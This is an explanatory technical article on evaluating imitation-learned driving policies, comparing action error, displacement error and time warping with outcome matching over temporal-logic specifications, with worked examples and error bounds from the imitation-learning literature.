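# Evaluating learned driving policies by outcome matching instead of action error

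## Two ways to compare a learned driver with the driver it copies

A driving policy is a function that takes a description of the road around a vehicle and returns a control action, such as a steering angle and a throttle position. Engineers can write this function by hand, or they can record someone driving and fit a neural network to the recording. The second approach is called imitation learning, and it requires a way to judge how closely the copy matches the original driver. Engineers can compare actions by giving the copy the recorded situations and measuring how far its steering and throttle differ from the driver's. They can also compare outcomes by running both drivers through the same simulated situations and checking whether the same things happen, such as both crashing or both breaking the speed limit. When there are several copies of one driver, the copy that matches best on actions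 may not be the one that matches best on outcomes.

### Learning to drive from recordings

Imitation is appealing because nobody has to write down what good driving is. A conventional planner minimises a cost function, a formula that assigns a number to every delay, jolt and near miss. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) point out in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that people find it hard to articulate the cost function they follow when driving, let alone formulate it mathematically. They can still demonstrate it. A demonstration is a sequence of state-action pairs, $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots$, where each state describes the situation at one instant and each action is what the driver did in it. The driver who supplies the demonstrations is called the expert, and the policy that learns from them is called the imitator. The expert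 need not be skilled, and may be a professional, a beginner, a hand-written controller or a neural network that stands in for a person.

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. It treats the recording as a list of inputs with their correct outputs, and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ until its predicted actions lie close to the recorded ones:

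$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ is usually a squared or absolute difference. The idea goes back to ALVINN, a 1989 neural network that mapped road images to steering commands. Architectures have changed a lot since then, but imitation of human or expert trajectories is still the dominant source of training signal, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

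Driving recordings vary widely in what they contain. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) used about 3.3 hours of driving in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, cut into 236,882 short windows. The inputs were five-frame histories of camera images, a laser-scanner view from above, vehicle telemetry and lane waypoints. The outputs were throttle, brake and steering, twenty times a second. *Specification-Guided Data Aggregation for Semantically Aware Imitation Learning* (Shah, DeCastro and colleagues, 2023) used 200 drives through a four-way intersection in the same simulator, or roughly 90,000 state-action pairs. Each state was only a short list of numbers giving the car's own location, velocity, heading and acceleration, plus the location and speed of one other car when it was in view, with some random noise added.

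### Action error, displacement error and time warping

Action error is the mean absolute difference, or L1 difference, between what the imitator would do and what the expert did in the same recorded states:

$$E_{\text{action}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert a_i - \pi_\theta(s_i)\rVert_1$$

Suppose at one instant the expert steers at 0.10 and holds the throttle at 0.50, while the imitator would steer at 0.05 and hold the throttle at 0.60. That state contributes 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 to the average. Some implementations also divide by the number of controls, which would give 0.075, so figures from different papers are not always on the same scale. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, note that absolute error gives large mistakes relatively less weight than squared error does. Evaluators normally compute absolute error on recordings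 held back from training. This takes one pass over the data and needs no simulator or vehicle, which accounts for much of the measure's popularity.

Many recent policies return a planned path instead of pedal and wheel positions, and for these the usual measure is displacement error, the distance in the plane between the imitator's path and the expert's. It comes in an average and a final version. With $\hat p_t$ and $p_t$ for the imitator's and the expert's positions at step $t$ of $H$,

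$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lVert \hat p_t - p_t\rVert_2, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_H - p_H\rVert_2 .$$

In *PAVE* (2025), a dataset for evaluating production autonomous vehicles, a plan covers five seconds at 20 points per second, so the average is taken over 100 distances.

Both versions compare positions at equal times, and a driver who follows the expert's exact line a moment late therefore scores badly. Dynamic time warping (DTW) removes that penalty. It pairs up the points of two sequences $x_1,\ldots,x_M$ and $y_1,\ldots,y_N$ in order, lets one point pair with several on the other side, and finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. As *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) sets out, the pairing must begin at both starting points, finish at both end points and never run backwards. A table of partial sums gives the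 answer:

$$D(i,j) = \lVert x_i - y_j\rVert_2 + \min\{D(i{-}1,j),\ D(i,j{-}1),\ D(i{-}1,j{-}1)\}, \qquad \text{DTW} = D(M,N)$$

with $D(0,0)=0$ and infinity elsewhere along the table's outer edge. Take an expert who passes the positions 0, 1, 2, 3 along a straight road and an imitator who waits one step and then does the same: 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. Over the four steps they share, the average displacement error is 0.75. The DTW distance is zero, because the expert's starting point can pair with both of the imitator's zeros. Since the total grows with the number of points, some users divide it by the length of the longer sequence, as *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) does when it compares pairs of vehicle trajectories. Whether to forgive lateness depends on the purpose. A car that reaches an intersection two seconds after the expert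 has traced the same line, but it may meet different traffic there.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Action error is computed on states $s_i$ that all come from the expert's own drive. If the imitator steers slightly left at one step, the next state is still the one the expert reached. This is called open-loop testing. In closed-loop testing, the imitator drives in a simulator or on a road, and each action helps determine the next state. A small drift to the left then carries over into later states, where the policy may correct it or make it worse.

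The nuPlan benchmark, built from 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities, supports both open-loop and closed-loop simulation. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe the open-loop mode as a playback of the recorded drive, during which the policy proposes trajectories that the car does not follow. In closed loop, the car follows them. If the policy then brakes earlier than the human did, a recorded car behind may run into it. To address this, nuPlan can replace recorded vehicles with simulated ones that use a simple car-following rule to respond to what is in front of them. Pedestrians and cyclists still move as recorded.

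Some tests fall between the two. In the first version of NAVSIM, a popular benchmark built on real sensor recordings, the policy plans once and the simulator carries out that plan for a few seconds. The policy receives no new observations during that time, and other road users don't react to it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes this as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics, which seems right because the policy never has to deal with a situation its own actions created.

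In closed-loop testing, a scenario is one complete setting of the simulated world: the road, the other vehicles, and every vehicle's starting position and speed. A rollout is the full trajectory a policy produces when it drives through a scenario. Action error can be computed without either one. Displacement error can be measured on a plan that is never executed or on the path of a finished rollout, so readers need to know which was used to interpret a reported figure.

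### The student driver

Shah and colleagues at UC Berkeley and the Toyota Research Institute motivate the comparison of outcomes with the example of a student driver. An instructor wants to understand when and how a particular student goes wrong. Because putting the student in a real car would be dangerous, the student drives in a simulator, and a policy learns from the recordings. The stated aim is for the policy to make the same mistakes as the student, not to drive as safely as possible. This is hardest in unusual situations. A student who drives hesitantly and keeps well away from other cars may never have had one cut in front, but the instructor would want to know how the student would respond.

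Shah and colleagues define "the same mistake" using properties, which are requirements that a rollout either satisfies or breaks. Their introductory example has two properties, avoiding collisions (A) and staying within the speed limit (B). Each combination of satisfied and broken properties is one specification, or outcome, so two properties give four outcomes.

| | Within the speed limit | Over the speed limit |
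|---|---|---|
| **No collision** | $A \wedge B$ | $A \wedge \neg B$ |
| **Collision** | $\neg A \wedge B$ | $\neg A \wedge \neg B$ |

Here $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". Each rollout falls into exactly one cell, since a car either collides during a drive or does not. With $l$ properties there are $2^l$ cells.

The comparison itself is then short. Let $\xi_E(e)$ and $\xi_I(e)$ be the rollouts of the expert and the imitator in scenario $e$, and let $\varphi(\xi)$ be the specification that a rollout falls under. Expert and imitator have an outcome match in $e$ when

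$$\varphi\big(\xi_E(e)\big) = \varphi\big(\xi_I(e)\big),$$

and the match rate is the share of scenarios in which this holds. The test is all or nothing. If the student speeds and hits another car, an imitator that hits the car at a legal speed has reproduced the collision but not the outcome, and the scenario counts as a mismatch. Equally, two rollouts can match while the cars take quite different lines through the intersection. What the test picks up is agreement on the events that someone thought worth naming, and it compares whole drives, so the consequences of early errors are part of what it measures.

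Shah and colleagues reported outcome matching alongside DTW distance and an L1 loss on recorded actions. The experts were CARLA's built-in autopilot and a neural network fitted to two hours of one person's simulated driving. Student drivers were the motivation for the method, but none took part in the experiments, so its use with them has not yet been demonstrated.

### Driving like the expert and driving well

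As the student example shows, fidelity, or whether a policy drives like its expert, is different from quality, or whether it drives well. Reports on driving policies often fail to separate the two. Outcome matching measures fidelity, as do action error, displacement error and DTW distance when the reference is the expert's own driving. Measuring quality requires a rule score, which grades how well the policy satisfies a set of rules, regardless of what the expert did.

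CARLA's Driving Score is a typical rule score. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, give it as

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i P_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the share of route $i$ that the policy completed and $P_i$ is a penalty factor for its infractions. A policy that covers 80% of a route with a penalty factor of 0.5 earns 0.40 for it. No term in the formula refers to an expert. nuPlan's closed-loop score works in a similar spirit: it multiplies a weighted average of progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and time to collision by factors that can fall to zero, for instance after an at-fault collision.

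Suppose another car cuts in and the student, driving at a legal speed, hits it. One imitator also hits it at a legal speed, while another brakes in time. The first matches the student's outcome and the second has the better rule score, and both results are correct. If the student had avoided the crash and kept to the speed limit, the two measures would agree, because matching a rollout with no violations means satisfying every property. Fidelity and quality therefore tend to rise together when the expert is competent. In *Urban Driver* (Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues, 2021), the imitator whose path stayed closest to the human's had far fewer collisions than plain behavioural cloning. The agreement was incomplete, though, because plain cloning had the largest distance from the expert but the best comfort figure of any policy in the table.

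This distinction is not the same as the one between open-loop and closed-loop testing. nuPlan scores closeness to the human in open loop and lawfulness, progress and comfort in closed loop, but Scheel and colleagues measured distance from the expert while the policy drove in their simulator, and outcome matching is closed-loop by definition. The kind of event measured does not determine the type of comparison either. Bhattacharyya and colleagues counted collisions, hard braking and off-road driving in the rollouts of policies trained on recordings from a Los Angeles highway, then compared the counts with those in the human data. One policy came closer to the human figures than behavioural cloning on everything except hard braking, which it hardly ever did. A rule score for comfort would reward the policy for rarely braking hard, but this made it a less accurate copy of human drivers.

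Comparing totals is less strict than matching outcomes scenario by scenario. If two drivers each collide in 10 of 100 scenarios, but never in the same one, their collision rates are identical even though their outcomes differ in at least 20 scenarios.

A company that wants to put passengers in a vehicle cares mainly about how well the policy drives, and imitation is a means to that end. Kieto, for example, reports that its policy drove for hours without human intervention on a road with no other traffic. This is evidence that the policy can drive competently in easy conditions, and it would be equally good evidence if the policy drove nothing like the person who made the recordings.

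Fidelity matters to people who need a model that drives as a human does, mistakes included, and not just one that drives well. Researchers who model human drivers need this, and so do builders of simulated traffic, because an automated vehicle that has only met faultless simulated drivers has had too easy a test. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes how many independent copies of imitation-learned driver models can populate a simulated road. Driver training is a third use, and the closest to the student example. Learned models already coach people in simulators. In an experiment in *Computational Teaching for Driving via Multi-Task Imitation Learning* (2024), seven people drove laps of a simulated racetrack with instructions from such a model while eight others practised alone. A faithful model of the learner would also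 make it possible to search thousands of scenarios for the ones in which that person is likely to crash, before choosing what to practise next.

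## Why a smaller action error can mean worse agreement on outcomes

Action error is the average absolute difference between the imitator's actions and the expert's, so it does not depend on when the differences occur or on their sign. Outcomes can depend on both, and on what a difference leads to later in the drive. An imitator can therefore have a smaller action error than another imitator and still collide, halt or speed in different scenarios from the expert.

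The examples below all use the same simple car, whose policy acts 20 times a second. Full throttle speeds the car up by 3 m/s², full braking slows it by 8 m/s², and smaller inputs have proportionally smaller effects. Each drive lasts 450 steps (22.5 seconds), about the average number of steps in the drives Shah and colleagues first recorded.

### Short events in a long average

Suppose another car surprises the expert, who brakes at 0.8 for 15 steps. The imitator does not brake at all, but agrees with the expert exactly for the rest of the drive. Its mean error is

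$$\frac{15 \times 0.8}{450} \approx 0.027.$$

Another imitator copies the braking perfectly, but its throttle is off by 0.05 at every step, alternately too high and too low. Its mean action error is 0.05, nearly twice that of the imitator that missed the brake. These errors almost cancel, so it ends the drive less than ten centimetres from where the expert would be. Missing the brake leaves the other imitator going 4.8 metres per second (17 km/h) faster than the expert after three quarters of a second. Despite its smaller action error, it may hit the car that the expert braked for.

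The effect gets stronger over a whole data set. If only one drive in five contains such an event, missing all of them adds 0.005 to the mean error, about a tenth of what the harmless throttle error adds. Aich and colleagues note that real driving recordings are almost entirely uneventful, so the average can hide poor behaviour in the few moments that matter for safety. Shah and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Their human-derived expert braked hard for only a few timesteps at the start of a manoeuvre, then eased off, and their imitators had trouble reproducing that pattern.

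An evaluator could give the braking steps more weight, but this requires deciding which steps matter. Making that decision is already much of the work of writing a specification.

### When the best prediction is never to brake

A policy trained to imitate a driver can respond only to its inputs. When those inputs are as sparse and noisy as in Shah and colleagues' experiments, they can be nearly identical in two situations that look different to the driver.

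Take a group of states that the imitator cannot tell apart. The expert brakes at 0.8 in 40% of them and does not brake in the other 60%. If the imitator always predicts a brake value $b$ between 0 and 0.8, its expected absolute error is

$$0.4\,(0.8-b) + 0.6\,b = 0.32 + 0.2\,b,$$

which is smallest at $b=0$. In general, the prediction that minimises L1 error is the conditional median, the value with half of the expert's actions on either side of it. Minimising squared error gives the mean instead, which here is 0.32. Shah and colleagues count braking as abrupt when it exceeds 40% of the car's maximum. Neither prediction ever crosses that line, although the expert crosses it in two cases out of five.

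Some policies avoid this by returning a probability distribution over actions and sampling from it. A policy that brakes at 0.8 in a random 40% of these states brakes as often and as hard as the expert, but its expected absolute error is 0.384, worse than the 0.32 for never braking. It also does worse in a paired comparison of outcomes, because it often brakes on different occasions from the expert. The two agree on whether braking was abrupt in $0.4^2+0.6^2=52\%$ of cases, against 60% for the policy that never brakes. However, comparing outcomes lets the evaluator see which ones are missing, and the never-braking policy reproduces none of the abrupt brakes.

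With one decision and one threshold, the median falls on the same side as the more common outcome. The median can do much worse when the expert is sure to brake but the moment is unpredictable. Suppose that near a hazard the expert has a one-in-ten chance of starting to brake at each step. In 99% of drives, the expert will start braking within 44 steps. But at every step before then, not braking is the likelier action, so the L1-optimal prediction is zero. Once the expert has started, the policy can detect the braking from the car's recorded deceleration and correctly predicts more. On the recordings it misses only the first braking step of each drive, for a mean error of $0.8/450 \approx 0.002$. When the same policy drives by itself, it never brakes, because its inputs never show the deceleration that would lead it to predict braking.

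Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) describe the same problem with stop signs in *ChauffeurNet*, a paper from the self-driving company Waymo. A network that receives the car's recent motion as an input may learn to stop only when the car is already slowing down. It then predicts a human driver's stops well but never starts braking for a stop sign when it drives the car itself. To counter this, the researchers removed the past motion from half of the training examples, which forced the network to rely on other cues.

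### Thresholds and direction

Action error changes smoothly with the imitator's controls, whereas a verdict stays the same over a wide range and then flips. Suppose the abrupt-braking threshold is 0.40 and the expert's hardest braking in a drive is 0.42. An imitator that brakes slightly less hard can fall below the threshold and get a different verdict from the expert, while one that brakes much harder gets the same verdict despite its larger action error.

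| Imitator's hardest braking | Difference from expert | Abrupt? | Same verdict as expert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.04 | no | no |
| 0.46 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| 0.90 | 0.48 | yes | yes |

The first two imitators have the same action error, but only one matches the expert's outcome. The third also matches, although its error is twelve times as large. It is fair to question whether the property should count the third as a match, since braking at 0.90 is far more violent than braking at 0.42.

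Direction matters in the same way when the requirement concerns other vehicles. In Aich and colleagues' example of merging on a freeway, a merge to the left and a merge to the right can be equally far from the recorded path, but if a car is alongside on one side, only the merge toward that car ends in a collision. Direction also determines whether small errors add up. The throttle error of 0.05 was harmless earlier because its sign alternated. If the throttle is 0.05 too high at every step, the mean error is still 0.05, but unless something corrects it, after 22.5 seconds the car is going 3.4 metres per second faster than the expert's and is 38 metres further down the road.

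Each added property has its own threshold, and an outcome match requires the expert and imitator to agree on every property. If they agree on each of three properties in 95% of scenarios, and the disagreements are independent, they match on all three in only 86%.

### Errors that change later states

When the imitator drives, each error also affects the states it will face next. The classic analysis is by Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let every step of a drive cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ drives for $T$ steps. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the imitator chooses a different action from the expert in a state drawn from the expert's own drives. This is the 0-1 loss, under which every difference counts as one full mistake. Then

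$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert. One factor of $T$ arises because there are $T$ steps at which the imitator can make its first mistake. The other arises because that mistake may take it into unfamiliar states, where it can go on paying the full cost for up to $T$ steps. With $T=450$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, mistakes with no after-effects would add 0.45 to the cost. The bound allows an increase of 202.

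In a follow-up paper, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note that the bound is tight, because in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the horizon. They also give a condition under which it does not. Suppose that one wrong action, followed by the expert taking over, raises the remaining cost by at most $u$. If $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the states that the imitator visits, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. For $u=5$ and the numbers above, that is 2.25. In driving, $u$ is small for a slight drift within the lane, which a competent driver corrects in a few steps, but large for a missed brake just before a crash, which nobody can correct. Recorded drives do not supply the error rate that this bound needs, so in DAgger, the method Ross and colleagues propose, the expert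 labels states that the imitator has reached.

Outcome matching scores the whole drive, so a long bad stretch counts as at most one mismatch. In a deterministic simulator, expert and imitator produce identical rollouts until their actions first differ, so their outcomes can differ only if at least one action does. With a per-step error rate of $\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, the chance of at least one difference is at most $T\epsilon$, and so is the mismatch rate. This bound is linear in the horizon, but it can still be high. In 450-step drives, an imitator that is right at 99.9% of steps could produce a different outcome from its expert in up to 45% of scenarios. If mistakes are independent, 36% of drives contain at least one.

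Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use this whole-drive view to revise the older theory. They bound the loss in total reward by $R$ times the probability that the two policies differ anywhere in the drive, where $R$ is the range of the total reward. They then study training with the log loss, which penalises the imitator for giving low probability to the expert's recorded action. For a deterministic expert and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

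$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ now stands for reward, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy and $n$ is the number of recorded drives. The horizon does not appear. A verdict counted once per drive has $R=1$ however long the drive is, so for outcomes this looks like very good news.

The theorem's conditions limit how well it applies to imitating a human driver. If the policy uses separate parameters at each step, the bound depends on the horizon again through the size of $\Pi$, although most practical systems use one network throughout. $\Pi$ must also contain the expert's policy, which is doubtful when the network cannot see everything the driver sees. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert acts partly at random and rewards accrue at every step, the number of drives needed to imitate the expert can grow with the square of the horizon. The theorem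 also describes what log-loss training can achieve with enough recordings, so it gives no guarantee for a policy just because its L1 error on a test set is low.

### Continuous controls

The bounds so far depend on how often the imitator's action equals the expert's. That makes sense for a choice among a few discrete moves, but steering and throttle are continuous, and an imitator that steers at 0.1001 when the expert steers at 0.1000 is counted as fully wrong under the 0-1 loss. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner approximates a function of one variable to within $1/n$ from $n$ exact samples, yet its expected 0-1 loss is 1, and the earlier bounds are useless at $\epsilon=1$.

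Their main theorem concerns systems that look easy to control because the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both with the expert in control and with no control at all. They construct problems with such systems in which an imitator can learn to have a small error on the expert's states. But if the imitator is smooth and deterministic, its error in execution grows at least like $1.05^H$ in the worst case, up to a ceiling, where $H$ is the horizon. After 100 steps the factor is about 130. For some systems that are unstable without the expert, the error grows like $2^H$, and no method that learns only from recordings can avoid it.

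A one-dimensional example in the same paper shows the mechanism. Let $x_t$ be the imitator's deviation from the expert's path, and let it change by

$$x_{t+1} = \xi\rho\, x_t + u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the imitator's correction, $\rho$ is greater than 1, and $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The expert stays at $x=0$, so its recordings contain no information about $\xi$. Close to zero, any smooth policy behaves roughly like $u=kx$ for some number $k$. With $\rho=1.1$, each step multiplies the deviation by either $k+1.1$ or $k-1.1$, and whatever $k$ is, one of these is at least 1.1 in size. If that is the true system, a deviation of one centimetre exceeds a metre within 50 steps. The imitator could have matched every recorded action perfectly, because none of the recordings shows how to recover.

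Simchowitz and colleagues also trained imitators on the system from their main proof. As training went on, the validation loss on expert data fell while the imitator's own rollouts got worse, so validation loss would have been a bad way to choose a checkpoint. They built the system to be difficult, though. Foster and colleagues found no growth with horizon in a simulated walking task with continuous controls, so exponential growth is possible but shouldn't be expected everywhere. Even on the difficult system, policies outside the theorem's assumptions did better, including diffusion policies, which sample their actions, and policies that commit to several actions at a time.

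L1 error does bound the cost if the imitator itself keeps the system stable. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. Suppose the imitator is Lipschitz with constant $L_\pi$, and that with the imitator in control the effect of a disturbance after $t$ steps is at most $C\rho^t$ times its original size, now with $\rho<1$. For step costs that are themselves Lipschitz with constant 1, Simchowitz and colleagues show that

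$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \frac{C\,(2+L_\pi)}{1-\rho}\; T\,E_{\text{action}},$$

with $J$ again a cost. For $C=1$, $\rho=0.9$ and $L_\pi=1$, the fraction is 30. The missed brake, with its mean error of 0.027, then gives a bound of 360 on a cost that cannot exceed 450. An error of 0.001 gives 13.5, which is at least informative. The trouble is that nobody can check the stability condition on recorded states, because it concerns what happens when the imitator leaves them.

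Better coverage in the data helps. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behavioural cloning avoids exponential growth in error when the expert's states are spread out enough, for instance when random disturbances keep pushing the expert off course. Bansal and colleagues had already broadened coverage by hand, shifting recorded positions by up to half a metre, turning the heading by up to 60 degrees, and adding smooth paths back to the original route.

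They compared a model trained by plain imitation with a full model that added the shifted examples and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and that switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the training examples. Plain imitation had the smaller displacement error on 10,000 held-out examples of human driving, but it drove worse in simulation. In 20 scenarios that began with the car off course, it never recovered, while the full model always did. In 20 more with a parked car in the way, plain imitation got past the car in 20% and hit it in 50%, while the full model got past in 90% and hit it in 10%. These tests measured driving quality rather than agreement with human outcomes, since no human drove the same scenarios. But the human recordings contained no collisions, so most of the crashes would probably have been outcome mismatches too.

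### When closeness guarantees the same outcome

Even a good bound on cost is not enough to determine whether outcomes match, because the bound applies to costs that change gradually, and a verdict changes abruptly. We also need the expert's margin, which is how far the expert's rollout is from changing its verdict.

Write a property as the requirement that some function $h$ of the state stays positive at every step. For "no collision", $h$ is the gap to the nearest vehicle. The margin of a rollout is its smallest value, $m(\xi)=\min_t h(x_t)$, and the rollout satisfies the property exactly when $m(\xi)>0$. (Temporal logic extends this to requirements with more complicated timing.) Let $h$ be Lipschitz with constant $L$, and let

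$$d = \max_t \lVert x^E_t - x^I_t\rVert$$

be the largest distance between the expert's and the imitator's states at the same time. At every step

$$h(x^I_t) \ge h(x^E_t) - L\,d \ge m(\xi_E) - L\,d,$$

so $m(\xi_I)\ge m(\xi_E)-L\,d$. Exchanging the two drivers gives the opposite inequality, and together they say that the margins differ by at most $L\,d$. If $L\,d<|m(\xi_E)|$, the imitator's margin must have the same sign as the expert's, and the verdict is the same. For several properties, the condition has to hold for each.

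Suppose the expert passes another car with 0.5 metres to spare, and the imitator is never more than 0.3 metres from where the expert was at the same moment. If the other car moves identically in both rollouts, the gap changes by at most the distance between the imitator's and expert's positions, so $L=1$ and the imitator clears the other car by at least 0.2 metres. If the other car reacts to the imitator, its change of position can also reduce the gap.

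This is a standard result in research on cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software controls physical parts. *EvTL* (2022), a paper on a temporal logic for such systems, gives a version of it as a corollary and calls it classic. Engineers often need to know whether a simplified model behaves like the full one, or whether a finished controller behaves like its design, and they call this conformance. In *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023) count two systems as conformant if, given the same input, the distance between their trajectories stays below a threshold with high probability. They show that if one of the two systems meets a requirement, the other does too, at least approximately.

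For a learned driver, the margin argument gives a floor under the match rate. Suppose the largest deviation $d$ is at most $r$ in a share $1-\delta$ of scenarios. A mismatch can occur only where $d$ exceeds $r$ or where the expert's margin is no larger than $L\,r$, so

$$\text{match rate} \ge 1-\delta-\Pr\big(|m(\xi_E)| \le L\,r\big).$$

If the imitator stays within 0.3 metres of the expert in 95% of scenarios, and the expert's margin is 0.3 metres or less in 12%, then at least 83% of outcomes match. Anyone with both sets of rollouts can count the matches directly. The lower bound is useful for requirements that haven't been written yet, because the same measured deviations can be used for any property with a known Lipschitz constant.

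However, a small mean error on recorded states does not satisfy the condition. The argument depends on the largest deviation, which can be large even when the mean is small. An average error of 0.002 over 450 steps is compatible with an error of 0.9 at one of them. The argument also depends on distances between states, whereas action error measures differences between controls. The missed brake added only 0.027 to the mean action error, but two seconds after the braking ended the imitator would be more than 11 metres ahead of the expert. Finally, the states have to come from the imitator's own rollout, which open-loop testing does not produce.

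Dynamic time warping distance is computed on real rollouts, but it does not penalize delays, and the argument depends on comparing positions at equal times. In *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) address this by reporting separate tolerances for time and space. Suppose the imitator's position is always within 0.3 metres of where the expert was at some moment no more than 0.1 seconds earlier or later. Another car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in 0.1 seconds. The expert's margin must therefore exceed 1.8 metres to rule out a collision, so a margin of 2 metres is enough but 1.5 metres is not.

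Shah and colleagues measure closeness to a collision by the smallest distance between the cars, and closeness to halting by the lowest speed. Neither number can go below zero, so an expert who collides or stops has a margin of exactly zero, and an imitator can come arbitrarily close to that rollout while just missing the other car or creeping forward instead of stopping. In their test set for the human-derived expert, which they had enriched with rare outcomes, the expert collided, halted or did both in 283 of 500 drives. The margin argument gives no guarantee for any of those drives. For collisions, a different scale, such as how hard the cars hit each other, would help if it varied smoothly between a near miss and a crash.

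### Large action errors with the same outcome

Similar actions can be sufficient for matching outcomes without being necessary. Suppose the expert alternates between pressing the throttle to 0.6 for half a second and releasing it for half a second, while the imitator holds it steady at 0.3. The two controls differ by 0.3 at every step, so the mean error is more than ten times that of the missed brake. If the drive begins halfway through a press, the speed differences largely cancel, and the two cars are never more than six centimetres apart. Any verdict about position with a margin above six centimetres is therefore the same for both cars.

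Rollouts can also be far apart and still match on outcomes. On an empty two-lane road, an imitator that stays in the other lane is about 3.5 metres from the expert throughout, yet both avoid collisions, keep moving and brake gently. To keep their definition general, Abbas and colleagues accept that two systems can fail their closeness test and still conform in the sense that a particular application requires.

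*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2020) instead defines two systems as conforming if they satisfy each requirement in a set with nearly the same probability. One of its tests compared how long neural-network lane-keeping controllers took to settle with how long a conventional controller took, which plans ahead using a model of the car. The larger networks conformed to the conventional controller, but a small one could fail to. Qin and colleagues object that two systems can pass such a test while individual trajectories differ enormously. Outcome matching partly answers this objection because it compares the two drivers in the same scenario, not just their overall rates. It still misses differences between trajectories that no property describes.

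Abbas and colleagues address that last problem by asking why anyone should test closeness if the finished system can be checked directly against its specification. They answer in part that most of a complex system's behaviour is never specified, and that a system that stays close to a trusted model will also resemble it in these unspecified respects. The same reasoning supports reporting a closed-loop distance alongside the match rate for a learned driver. It gives much less support to reporting action error on recorded states, which can be small when the two drives are far apart and large when they are nearly identical.

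## Writing the specifications

Outcome matching needs a program that checks whether a rollout satisfies each property. "Do not brake abruptly" is too vague for a program to check. Someone has to choose the quantity to measure, the threshold, and the part of the drive the requirement covers, and decide whether a breach lasting a twentieth of a second counts. These choices determine which differences between expert and imitator the comparison can detect.

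### Signal temporal logic

Engineers often write such requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that vary over time. Its basic statement is an inequality $f(x(t)) \ge 0$, where $x(t)$ is the state of the drive at time $t$. For a speed limit of 10 metres per second, $f(x(t)) = 10 - v(t)$, where $v(t)$ is the car's speed.

Two operators add timing. With the "always" operator $G$, the formula $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ is true at time $t$ if $\varphi$ holds at every moment from $t+a$ to $t+b$. With the "eventually" operator $F$, the formula $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ holds at one or more of those moments. Without an interval, both operators cover the whole drive. They can also sit inside each other:

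$$G_{[0,4]}\,F_{[0,2]}\,\big(10 - v(t) \ge 0\big)$$

This formula requires that, for every moment in the first four seconds, the car is at or below the speed limit at some point in the following two seconds. The driver may speed briefly but must soon slow down.

STL also has a quantitative semantics, which gives each formula a margin $\rho$ as well as a verdict. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, list the rules for computing it:

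$$\rho(f \ge 0,\,t) = f(x(t)), \qquad \rho(\neg\varphi,\,t) = -\rho(\varphi,\,t), \qquad \rho(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2,\,t) = \min\{\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\}$$

$$\rho(G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t) = \min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t'), \qquad \rho(F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t) = \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')$$

A positive margin means that the rollout satisfies the formula and a negative one that it breaks it. A margin of exactly zero leaves the verdict open. Suppose a monitor samples the speed once a second:

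| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 8 | 11 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| $10 - v$ | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| Largest value from now to 2 s ahead | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | | |

The smallest number in the last row is 1, so the drive satisfies the formula with a margin of 1 m/s. If the car had been going 10.5 m/s at second 3, it would have been over the limit from second 1 to second 5, and the margin would have been −0.5.

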